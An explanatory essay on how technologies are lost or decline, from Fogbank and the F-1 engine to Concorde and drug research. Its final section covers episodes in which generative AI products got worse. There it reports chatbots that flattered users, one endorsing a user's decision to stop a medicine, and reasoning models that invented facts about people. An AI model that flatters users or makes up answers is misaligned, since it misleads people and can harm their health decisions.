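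Their other main case, Easter Island, has become less convincing since they wrote. They treated a population collapse before Europeans came as established, and linked the collapse to the islanders' loss of seaworthy boats and methods for moving the great statues. In 2024, J. Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the genomes of 15 islanders showed no sign of such a collapse. The loss of the island's script fits the general idea better. In the 1860s, slave raids and smallpox killed most of the population, including nearly everyone who could read the script, and nobody has deciphered it since.

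The Black Death is a difficult case for the model. It killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, yet Europeans did not forget how to make important goods, and mechanical clocks and cannon spread over the following century. One likely reason is that survivors earned more and could buy a greater variety of goods. Towns, guilds and trade routes also survived, so a town that lost its last bell-founder could hire one from elsewhere. A large fall in population is not enough to cause regress if demand and contact continue.

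Aiyar and colleagues think the danger was greatest before printing and mass schooling, when most technical knowledge existed only in people's heads. A blueprint in a library can outlast a generation that has no use for it. But they add that tacit knowledge, the know-how that practitioners have not fully written down, may still be lost when an industry's workforce changes.

### What the documents leave out

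The sociologist Harry Collins found an example of tacit knowledge in the early 1970s, when several British laboratories were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. The design had been published, but no laboratory he studied got one working from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had all been in touch with people who had already built one. Even a scientist who had made a working laser could fail with the next, because he did not know which details mattered.

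In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the same idea to a technology that most people consider impossible to forget. Designers at the American weapons laboratories told them in interviews that equations and computer programs did not settle every question, so designers also relied on judgement. Newcomers acquired it over years of working beside experienced colleagues and seeing how their predictions compared with test results. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design work also stopped and the last experienced people retired, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense have been uninvented, because anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat some of the original research.

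MacKenzie and Spinardi did not claim that the weapons would be gone for good. Later designers would know that such weapons could be built, and would have better computers and a large public literature. MacKenzie and Spinardi also relied on the history of countries that had built the weapons and found it harder than they expected. This evidence is hard to interpret because those countries were short of secret documents and materials as well as experience. Interviews with experts are also hard to interpret, because few experts would describe their own judgement as dispensable.

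### Fogbank

A few years later the American government found that it could no longer make a secret material, code-named Fogbank, that is used in some nuclear warheads. Workers at a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it from 1975 until 1989, and the government later took down the production facility. In 2000 the government decided to refurbish an ageing type of warhead and needed more Fogbank.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the agency responsible for the country's warheads had kept few records of how workers made Fogbank, a warhead material, in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The agency built a new plant but had trouble making Fogbank there, and the first refurbished warheads were at least a year late. It spent about $69 million solving the problem.

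Missing records were only part of the problem. According to the Los Alamos laboratory's *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), the new workers followed the old process as well as they could reconstruct it, but the product still was not right. Investigators eventually found that an improved cleaning process for one ingredient was removing an impurity that the final product needed. The original workers had never known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded it or told anyone. Once chemists had found the cause, they could control the impurity deliberately, and the new makers understood the material better than the original ones had.

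MacKenzie and Spinardi had predicted a slightly different loss. They were concerned mainly with designers' judgement, whereas this failure was in a factory process that nobody had fully understood even when it worked.

### The F-1 engine

Five F-1 engines lifted each Saturn V rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. The engines last flew in 1973. Every design document from the project is still on file, according to a *WIRED* article quoted in *Technically Lost*, despite a popular legend that NASA threw away the plans.

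The documents do not describe the engines completely. Engineers in the 1960s worked under severe time pressure, testing and changing parts until they were good enough. Workers then built each engine by hand, and each has quirks that no drawing records. The engineers also never fully understood why their final arrangement for injecting the fuel worked. In early versions, the fuel burned so unstably that it could destroy an engine in a fraction of a second. The team tried one arrangement after another until they found one that worked, setting off small bombs inside running engines to check that the flame would settle down again.

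About forty years later, a group of young NASA engineers took apart a stored F-1 to learn how it worked. Some of its bolts required special tools, which the engineers designed by scanning the engine's surface. In early 2013 they fired one section of an engine on a test stand. *Technically Lost* overstates this work by describing it as almost entirely re-engineering the F-1. Companies proposed a modernised version with far fewer parts, but NASA chose other boosters and nobody has built a new F-1. Engineers clearly could not just restart production from the drawings, but nobody knows how long a serious attempt would take.

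In this case, the ability to produce a particular engine declined, but knowledge of rocket engines in general kept growing. Since 2022, two rockets with more thrust than the Saturn V have flown using other designs. The loss would have hurt people who had planned on getting the same engine again.

### The Royal Navy and scurvy

The Royal Navy's loss of its cure for scurvy is in some ways more worrying, because the Navy never stopped using what it believed was the cure. Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C and killed enormous numbers of sailors on long voyages. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave each of six pairs of sick men a different treatment, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered quickly. By 1799 the Navy was issuing lemon juice throughout the fleet, and scurvy almost disappeared from its ships.

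Nobody knew what the juice contained. Most doctors thought it worked against scurvy because it was acidic, and sailors used "lemon" and "lime" loosely. Around 1860 the Navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from Britain's colonies in the West Indies, which were at least as acidic. But limes have much less vitamin C, and processing destroyed a good part of that, so the new juice was nearly useless.

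The mistake went unnoticed because steamships had made voyages shorter. Most crews reached port and fresh food before they could develop scurvy, so the juice seemed to work. It failed on long journeys, such as the British Arctic expedition of 1875, whose men fell ill despite carrying lime juice. Many doctors then concluded that citrus had never reliably cured scurvy. Some blamed tainted meat instead, a theory that still influenced Robert Falcon Scott's Antarctic expeditions in the early 20th century. In 1907 two Norwegian researchers, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, produced scurvy in guinea pigs by feeding them only grain, which gave scientists a way to test foods. By the early 1930s chemists had isolated vitamin C.

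Lind's book was in libraries throughout this time, the Navy was large and rich, and thousands of people had given or taken the original cure. None of this preserved the knowledge, because the Navy required sailors to drink the juice but had no correct explanation of why it worked. Officials therefore had no reason to think that changing the fruit would matter, and doctors misread the later failures as evidence against the cure itself.

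### Which conditions predict loss

*Technically Lost* suggests that an advanced technology is easiest to lose when it is secret, when engineers developed it by trial and error with little theory, when it depends on tacit knowledge or custom-made parts, or when production stops for some time. In some cases, a gap of little more than a decade seems to be enough. The three modern losses meet these conditions to different degrees.

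| Condition | Fogbank | F-1 engine | Cure for scurvy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few practitioners | Yes | Only later, as staff retired | No |
| Secrecy | Yes | Not the main obstacle | No |
| Interrupted production | Yes | Yes | No, but the product changed |
| Success without understanding | Yes | In part | Yes |

The only condition that played some part in all three cases was that people used a method without understanding why it worked. People can repeat such a method while conditions stay the same, but it can fail when a supplier, an ingredient or a machine changes. Damascus steelmaking may have failed this way when its ore changed.

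Secrecy matters mostly because it keeps the number of practitioners small and limits what they write down, even for ordinary products. According to *Technically Lost*, McDonald's changed the recipe for its special sauce in 1991, lost the original, and had to work it out again with a supplier in 2004. But a small, secretive group can preserve a skill for a very long time if it keeps making the product and training successors. The Zildjian family has kept a method of making cymbals secret for about 400 years and still sells them.

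This comparison also shows that the whole list, like the catalogues of lost technologies, leaves out technologies that survived. The list can therefore help someone decide which technologies to worry about, but not estimate how likely any of them is to disappear.

Technical knowledge can disappear without a catastrophe, despite the usual claim that it takes one. Britain in the 1860s and the United States in the 1990s both lost technical knowledge while they were among the richest and most powerful countries in the world. The Black Death was about as bad a catastrophe as Europe has known, yet Europe lost very little technology because of it.

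Catastrophes matter more for how long a loss lasts than for whether it happens. The Americans were making Fogbank again within about a decade of deciding they needed it, because they had chemists, money and a few old records. Post-Roman Britain took almost 300 years to get the potter's wheel back. When the surrounding economy survives, people can usually recover a lost technique if they want it badly enough, though nobody has wanted the F-1 enough to try. Even a decade is a long time for anyone who depends on the product.

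A technology is fairly safe from being lost while enough people keep making it and some of them know why it works. Computer files are a partial exception, since anyone who holds an AI model's stored weights can copy them without the errors in Henrich's formula. But the skill of training a new model still has to pass from person to person through documents, code and experience.

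## Why do technologies that still work get abandoned or become worse?

People also stop using technologies they still know how to make, usually because they have found something they prefer. *Extinct*, an essay in Places Journal about objects that have gone out of use, gives the slide rule, which electronic calculators replaced, as a typical example. Many governments have phased out the incandescent light bulb because it turns most of its electricity into heat. Few people are worse off for these changes. But some services have got worse and stayed worse for decades, in peacetime, while the science behind them kept advancing.

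### Concorde

In the early 1950s, a flight from London to New York took 15 hours or more, including fuel stops. Jet airliners cut this to seven or eight hours. Concorde, an Anglo-French airliner that cruised at twice the speed of sound, flew the route from 1977 and took about three and a half hours. Since British Airways retired it in October 2003, the trip has again taken seven or eight hours. A Concorde set the airliner record from New York to London, flying with the wind, at 2 hours 53 minutes in 1996. In February 2020, a Boeing 747 made that trip in 4 hours 56 minutes with help from a storm's tailwind.

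*Extinct* treats Concorde as a rare case of a technology that ended because of a catastrophic failure. In July 2000 one of the aircraft caught fire while taking off from Paris and crashed, killing 113 people. But the airlines modified the others and resumed flights in November 2001, so the crash cannot fully explain why Concorde was abandoned.

Concorde's business was weak from the start. Its makers forecast sales of 350 aircraft but had only two customers, Air France and British Airways, which had seven each. It burned about as much fuel on an Atlantic crossing as a 747 carrying roughly four times as many people, and the price of oil quadrupled before Concorde carried any paying passengers. Its sonic boom kept it to routes over the sea, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land. British Airways made an operating profit on Concorde in many years, but only because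 taxpayers had paid to develop it. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, fewer people bought expensive tickets, and Airbus, which had taken over support for the design, wanted much more money to maintain such a small, ageing fleet. Both airlines stopped flying Concorde in 2003.

The American ban may soon end. In July the Federal Aviation Administration proposed replacing it with a limit on the boom that reaches the ground, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). An aircraft flying slightly faster than sound at high altitude can meet such a limit in the right weather, because the warmer air below bends the boom back upwards. NASA is also testing the X-59, a research aircraft designed to make a quiet thump instead of a boom. Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026)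 reported that by early June it had made 15 flights and reached Mach 0.95, just short of the speed of sound.

The American company Boom Supersonic plans to bring back supersonic passenger flights with an airliner called Overture, which would cruise at Mach 1.7, slower than Concorde. Boom wanted to begin service in 2029, 26 years after Concorde retired, but the chief executive of United Airlines, one of its customers, said in October 2026 that it would take longer. UA.News' *United CEO doubts Overture will be ready in 2029*, citing Ars Technica, also reports that Boom finished its factory in 2024 but has left it mostly idle, and that airlines have made only conditional agreements to buy the plane. In the meantime, Boom is preparing to sell gas turbines to data centres.

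### Crewed flights to the Moon

Twelve people walked on the Moon between July 1969 and December 1972, and nobody has done so since. When the flights stopped, engineers knew more than ever about how to get there. NASA had cancelled three more planned landings in 1970, and two Saturn V rockets it had already bought never flew.

Demand for Moon landings had disappeared. The United States went to the Moon mainly to get there before the Soviet Union, and once it had won, it had little reason to keep paying. NASA's share of the federal budget fell from more than 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent by the mid-1970s. The historian Roger Launius collected opinion polls from the period and found that a majority of Americans thought the programme was worth its cost only around the time of the first landing.

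Nobody travelled beyond low Earth orbit again until April 2026, when Artemis II took a crew around the Moon without landing (Infobae, *El jefe de la NASA detalló la nueva estrategia*, 2026). In 2019 the American government set 2024 as the date for the next landing, which is now planned for 2028. Under the plan NASA (2026) presented in October, the crew of Artemis III will stay in Earth orbit in 2027 and practise docking with test versions of two landers, from SpaceX and Blue Origin, before Artemis IV makes the landing. Neither lander has carried anyone yet, so the date could easily slip again.

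The Apollo flights to the Moon ended for lack of demand, and NASA's ability to make such flights then declined because it was out of practice. Apollo took eight years from President Kennedy's announcement to the first landing. Artemis will need at least nine from its announcement in 2019, despite far better computers and materials. A smaller budget explains much of the difference, but NASA also could not simply reorder its old equipment, as the F-1 engine showed. Its current head, Jared Isaacman, told an interviewer that for now he worries less about whether the landers are ready than about launching big rockets at least once a year. NASA also redesigned a fuel-line part in its own workshops for about a tenth of an outside supplier's estimate, which its programme manager calls an example of rebuilding skills that the agency used to buy in.

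### Eroom's law

Drug research has become less efficient even though people want new medicines as much as ever, so falling demand cannot explain the decline. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs approved in the US each year per billion dollars of industry research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. This was a fall of about 80-fold over 60 years. They called the trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, because Moore's law describes the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

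Over the same period the tools improved. Chemists could make hundreds of times as many candidate molecules a year, and machines read DNA more than a billion times faster than in the 1970s. Scannell and colleagues suggest several reasons why this did not help. New drugs have to be better than the old ones, which become cheap when their patents expire. They compare this to a music business in which every new song has to beat the Beatles' back catalogue, which is free and which nobody ever tires of. Regulators also ask for more evidence after each scandal and rarely ask for less later. Companies added staff and projects too freely, and they relied too much on screening huge numbers of molecules against a single biological target, which may poorly predict what a drug will do in a patient.

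The measure is imperfect because it counts a drug that cures a common disease the same as one that slightly improves on its rivals. It also makes early drug research look more productive than it was, because American companies did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1962. The regulator later reviewed some 3,400 older products and judged about 1,000 ineffective. Dividing a year's approvals by the same year's spending is crude, since drugs take years to develop, but Scannell and colleagues still found a steep decline when they allowed for a five-year delay.

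In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Michael Ringel, Scannell and two colleagues reported that the number of drugs per billion dollars stopped falling around 2010 and then rose. The American regulator approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and has typically approved about 50 a year since 2018. Ringel and colleagues think companies have become better at choosing biological targets, partly thanks to human genetics. Many of the newer drugs treat rare diseases, which need smaller trials and have fewer patients, so health benefits may have recovered less than the number of drugs. Companies still produce far fewer drugs per dollar than they did in the 1950s.

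Patients kept the old drugs during those 60 years, and new ones continued to arrive. But the claim that progress would continue at a steady rate for a given effort proved false. The industry maintained its output only by spending far more.

### The rising cost of nuclear reactors

Products usually get cheaper to make as manufacturers gain experience. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes how each doubling of the total number built typically cuts the cost per unit by a constant fraction. If the fraction is 20 per cent, the eighth unit comes after three doublings and costs 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about half, as much as the first. Nuclear reactors in the United States and France followed this pattern until about 1970, when their costs began to rise.

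Korzekwa mostly blames regulation and public opposition. He estimates that safety oversight made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build, and argues that utilities then ordered fewer of them, so builders had less chance to learn. He probably puts too much of the blame on regulation. In a 2020 study of American plants, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed over half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising workers. Strict rules may add to these costs, but so does bad management.

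Reactors became more expensive to build even in France, where one state-owned utility built dozens of similar ones quickly and with little opposition. In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, Arnulf Grubler (2010) estimated that the cost per kilowatt of capacity more than tripled in real terms between the early reactors and the last. The utility had not published the cost of individual reactors, so he worked it out from its yearly spending. In 2012 the French national audit office published the actual figures, and the rise was much smaller. In 2010 prices, the first pair of large reactors cost about €1.07 million per megawatt, the pair at Chooz €2.06 million, and the final pair, at Civaux, €1.37 million. Costs rose mostly when the utility moved to a new and larger design, and they tended to fall when it repeated a design.

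In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. They found that costs rose steeply in the United States, rose more mildly in several other countries and fell in South Korea. They concluded that nothing about reactors makes them inevitably more expensive. Grubler and two colleagues replied that the Korean figures came from the industry and had not been independently audited. They also objected that the study used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest by treating a plant as if it were built in one night. Leaving out interest hides much of the cost of delays. For example, a plant might cost $5 billion, paid in equal yearly instalments with money borrowed at 7 per cent. With interest, the bill on completion is about $5.75 billion if the work takes five years and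 about $6.9 billion if it takes ten, although the overnight cost is the same.

The cost of building nuclear reactors has not clearly started to fall in the United States or France, where its rise first attracted attention. Two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, which opened in 2023 and 2024, cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. Flamanville 3 in France was 12 years late when it began supplying electricity in December 2024. China has kept its costs fairly level by building similar reactors one after another. The decline is regional, as it was with pottery in post-Roman Britain, and engineers elsewhere can still do the work that American and French builders now struggle with.

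### Guns in Japan

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. Noel Perrin, a professor of English, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that by the end of the century Japan had more guns than any other country, and that it then went back to the sword. From 1607 the Tokugawa shoguns, the country's military rulers, concentrated gun-making in a few places, required permission for each order, and approved fewer and fewer orders. Perrin thought the samurai disliked guns because a farmer could use one to kill a trained swordsman, and that Japan could safely give guns up because no one was likely to invade. He wanted the story to show that people can give up a dangerous weapon, and he had nuclear weapons in mind.

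His critics accept that gun-making declined but dispute that Japan gave up guns. The shoguns had ended the civil wars, and their armies had almost nobody to fight between 1638 and the 1850s, so orders for guns would have fallen under any policy. Lords kept guns in their castles throughout. Villages also had a great many, which the historian David Howell describes as farm tools because peasants used them against the boar and deer that ate their crops.

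The critics are more convincing about use, since many Japanese farmers still had guns. Perrin's case is stronger on stagnation. Japanese smiths kept making matchlocks while Europeans adopted flintlocks and then percussion caps, and Japan was badly outgunned when American warships arrived in 1853. Its rulers then bought and copied modern weapons within a couple of decades.

### Technologies that people decline to pursue

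Guns suited the shoguns' rivals more than the shoguns, so the shoguns had good selfish reasons to restrict them. The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter test of restraint in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others.

Korzekwa draws on three case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger. The first is nuclear power, which Italy banned. The second is geoengineering, which includes spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Korzekwa puts its possible benefits at $1–10 trillion a year and its cost at about a thousandth of that, yet climate scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. The third is testing covid vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers. He thinks this might have made vaccines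 available more than a month earlier, but nobody ran such a trial until regulators had already approved several vaccines.

Social norms and regulators' incentives are two recurring reasons that working technologies get abandoned or become worse. Companies that break a strong social norm risk their reputation as well as a fine. Regulators get blamed if they approve something harmful, but get hardly any blame if they block something useful. Norms can weaken quickly, though. After the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper in 2006 on using particles to cool the planet, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

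Korzekwa's main doubt about his own cases is whether anyone was really tempted. Society would have gained enormously from earlier vaccines, but Pfizer might have sold about the same number of doses either way. He is unsure whether any one actor could have gained closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. Two of his three cases concern things that people never did on a large scale, so only nuclear power can count as a technology going backwards.

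### Search engines and the people who game them

A search engine's results can get worse even if its engineers improve the software every month, because people study how it ranks pages and redesign their own pages to appear at the top. An aeroplane doesn't have this problem, since it works the same way whatever its passengers want.

In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tested the common complaint that Google's search results are getting worse. They ran 7,392 queries on Google (through the privacy service Startpage), Bing and DuckDuckGo, each consisting of "best" followed by a type of product, such as headphones or anvils. They collected the top 20 results in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they used ChatNoir, a simple research engine that searches a fixed collection of web pages.

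The researchers counted pages with affiliate links, which earn a website a commission when a reader clicks one and buys something. These links can be harmless, but they reward a site for ranking highly whether or not it has tested the products. In the fixed collection, 2.35 per cent of pages had them, compared with 18 per cent of ChatNoir's results, 29 per cent of Google's, 41 per cent of DuckDuckGo's and 42 per cent of Bing's. Higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links and more repetitive text on average. ChatNoir's lower share does not show that it is a better engine, because it also found fewer reviews of any kind and spammers have no reason to target it.

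Over the year, spam sites often vanished from the results after Google updated its ranking, and affiliate pages then gradually returned. Bing made the largest cut, reducing the number of links on its most link-heavy pages by almost 70 per cent between February and August 2023. Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start, but the text of the results became more repetitive on all the engines.

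Barry Schwartz of Search Engine Roundtable (2024) had a point when he complained that headlines were presenting the study as proof that Google had got worse. The study covers one year and one kind of query, and the researchers did not ask users whether they had found what they wanted. It doesn't show whether Google was better in 2010, but it is good evidence that quality in this part of search depends on constant defence.

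That defence can face legal challenges. Some spammers pay a respected website to host their pages so that the pages rank higher in search results. Google demotes such pages, and the European Commission is investigating whether this treats publishers unfairly. Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* calls the investigation misguided and likely to harm users, though Google has a stake in the outcome. Publishers earn money from some of these arrangements, so a rule that helps searchers can hurt publishers.

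### When the provider gains from a worse service

Spammers are outsiders, but the writer Cory Doctorow blames the owners of online platforms for making them worse, and in 2022 he coined the word "enshittification" for this process. In his account, a platform first treats its users well, often at a loss, until their friends, purchases or habits make it hard to leave. It then makes the service worse for users to attract advertisers and sellers. Once the advertisers and sellers depend on the platform too, the owner raises their fees and keeps most of the value. He thinks owners have always wanted to do this, but used to be held back by competition, regulation, software that let users take their data elsewhere, and employees who refused to cooperate.

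The main objection to Doctorow's account is that the early service was never going to last. Investors subsidized cheap taxi rides and free delivery in the hope of later profits, so the later price may just be what the service costs. Doctorow would answer that the subsidy is part of how companies trap customers, because it drives out competitors. If only the subsidy has ended, the decline should stop once the company covers its costs, but a company with trapped customers can keep making the service worse.

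Google Search is a useful test of Doctorow's theory because it has been very profitable for more than twenty years. In 2024, US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. His ruling describes a 2020 internal study in which Google found that it could make its results significantly worse without losing search revenue. The study strongly supports Doctorow's claim that competition no longer protected users, but it does not prove that Google chose to make its results worse. There is less support for his claim that the platform eventually dies, since Google and Facebook still have billions of users.

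### What people used instead

In most of these cases people had some kind of substitute, and whether it was good enough depended on what they wanted.

| What declined | What people used instead | How well it made up for the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Supersonic travel | Cheaper, slower flights and video calls | Well for most travellers, badly for those in a hurry |
| Crewed flights to the Moon | Robots, some of which brought back rock | Well for much of the science, not at all for human exploration |
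| New drugs per dollar | Older drugs and bigger research budgets | Well where a good treatment existed, badly elsewhere |
| Affordable reactors in the West | Coal and gas, later wind and solar | Well for the supply of electricity, with more air pollution for decades |
| Guns in Japanese warfare | Swords, bows and a long peace | Well until 1853 |
| Product searches free of spam | Forums and paid product tests | Partly, and with more effort |

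None of the six substitutes was as good for everyone as what it replaced. The slide rule is closer to the usual case, since these six are well known because people missed what they lost. But the six do show that the best available service can get worse for a long time without war or collapse. Atlantic passengers have been without a supersonic airliner for 23 years. No one flew to the Moon for 53 years. Drug research became less productive for about 60 years, even as biologists discovered the structure of DNA and sequenced the whole human genome.

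## Have generative AI products ever become worse?

ChatGPT opened to the public only in November 2022, so no generative AI product has had time to decline for decades, as drug research did. But several have got worse for days, weeks or months, and in some cases the provider has published measurements of the decline. The developers had not lost any knowledge, so they could often fix the problem by undoing a change.

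### The prime-number test

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by early summer many users were complaining that it had become less clever. That July, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published the first well-known test of the complaint, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They gave the same questions to OpenAI's March and June snapshots of GPT-4. When asked whether a number was prime, the March version answered correctly 97.6 per cent of the time and the June version 2.4 per cent.

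Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, noticed that every number on the list was prime. They tried numbers that were not prime and concluded that neither version was checking whether a number was prime. The March version usually answered "prime" and the June version usually answered "not prime", whatever the number, so their scores depended mostly on which numbers the testers chose.

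| Guess | Score on primes only | Score on other numbers only | Score on an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always "not prime" | 0% | 100% | 50% |

A small adjustment in training could switch a model from one guess to the other, and a test containing only primes would then suggest that it had lost a skill it never had. More broadly, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capability, which is what it can do if someone finds the right way to ask, from its behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular request. They made the same objection to the programming results. The share of answers that ran as working code had fallen from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code and the test did not remove them.

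Chen, Zaharia and Zou then repeated the test with 500 primes and 500 other numbers. The March version scored 84 per cent and the June version 51 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. They said the score fell partly because the June version more often ignored an instruction to work step by step. The original figures had exaggerated the decline, but the March version had apparently been doing more than guessing. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that, for users whose software had relied on the March version, a change in behaviour can do as much harm as a lost capability.

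### Flattery and invented facts

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version praised almost anything its users wrote. One Reddit user said ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking a medicine (Infobae, 2026). OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions, such as thumbs-up clicks.

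Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured flattery. The trial may have hidden the problem, because people like to hear that they are right. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a later Stanford study in which 11 models sided with the user in personal dilemmas 49 per cent more often than humans did. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right.

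The same month, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Both were better than the earlier o1 at difficult mathematics and programming, but they made up answers more often on PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about public facts about people.

| Model | Right answers | Invented answers |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
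| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI suggested that o3 made more claims overall, and so more true and more false ones. Per hundred questions, it gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more invented ones. On these questions, o3 was better only for users who thought an invented answer did less than about 70 per cent (12/17) as much harm as a right answer did good. A user who checked every answer might well have preferred o3. o4-mini gave fewer right answers and more invented ones than o1, but it was smaller and cheaper, and small models generally store fewer facts.

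### Faults that users noticed first

Anthropic has twice published a post-mortem after users complained that its Claude models had got worse. The first, in September 2025, described three faults in how the company ran its models. One fault, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first, but the share rose after a routine change on 29 August and reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. Anthropic's system also tended to send a user's later requests to the same server, so some people repeatedly got poor answers while others noticed nothing.

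The other two faults began in late August and affected how some servers selected the next piece of text. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer. Anthropic's tests had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company fixed them during September and said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

The second post-mortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), covers three changes to the product layer. The changes affected Claude Code, a tool for programmers, and two related products, but not customers who sent requests directly to the model through Anthropic's programming interface (API).

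| Began in 2026 | What changed | What went wrong | Undone or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Anthropic cut the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | The software began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour | A bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive | 10 April |
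| 16 April | A new instruction told the models to keep their text short | The quality of the code fell | 20 April |

The change in reasoning effort was deliberate. A model usually gives better answers if it works for longer, but the user has to wait and uses up more of their allowance. At high effort, Claude Code sometimes worked for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable, so the company made it the default and told users why. Most users kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent. Anthropic later called the change the wrong trade-off. In the same post, the company writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is fair if it refers to the weights, but here Anthropic knowingly gave up some quality for speed.

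Anthropic had meant to delete the old reasoning only once, when a user came back to an idle session, to make resuming cheaper. A bug repeated the deletion for the rest of the session, so Claude kept losing the record of why it had made its earlier choices as it worked. Human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of software test all missed the bug. Two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. In later reviews of the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see enough of the surrounding code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

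The length instruction told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and, for most tasks, no more than 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of testing showed no drop in performance. Anthropic later ran a wider range of tests, removing the instructions one line at a time to see the effect of each. In one test, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did 3 per cent worse with the length instruction in place.

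These changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems", although the models were not to blame. Anthropic calls the idle session a corner case, but Willison had 11 old sessions open when he wrote and estimated that he spent more time in sessions like these than in recent ones.

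Nobody outside Anthropic can check most of this, and bugs are a more comfortable explanation for the company than cost-cutting. But Anthropic also admitted that its customers had been right and that its own tests had failed, and it had no obvious reason to invent that.

### The autumn of 2026

OpenAI gave users of ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans a model called GPT-6 Luna on 7 October 2026. OpenAI's technical report on the model, known as a system card, is *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). On 29 October OpenAI replaced the model with a new version that gives shorter and less flattering answers. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans get the new version only after using up their allowance of the main model.

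In an addendum to the system card, OpenAI reported that the 29 October version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures it used. It gave the error rates only as a chart, according to Infobae, but the addendum contains figures for other tests, including HealthBench, which scores answers to health questions against criteria written by doctors, and MentalHealthBench, which covers situations involving mental health.

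| Measure | 7 October | 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |
| Average answer, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |

The answers became about 12 per cent shorter, which left less room to meet the doctors' criteria. But OpenAI adjusts the main score for length, so brevity alone should not explain the fall unless the adjustment is poor. The smallest change, 0.8 points on HealthBench Professional, could easily be luck. The fall on MentalHealthBench, 3.05 points, is easier to judge because OpenAI gives a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. If the old version's was the same, the standard error of the difference is √(0.97² + 0.97²), or about 1.4 points. The fall is 2.2 times that, and luck alone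 would produce a gap that large about one time in forty. All five health scores fell and all six error rates rose, so the decline is probably real, though small.

The error rates were still lower than those of GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. Free ChatGPT was therefore more accurate at the end of October than in August, but less accurate than on 7 October. OpenAI may have considered less flattery worth the loss of accuracy, but the change in flattery is harder to assess. According to Infobae, the AI website Mixed complained that OpenAI's announcement contained neither sample conversations nor comparative results on flattery.

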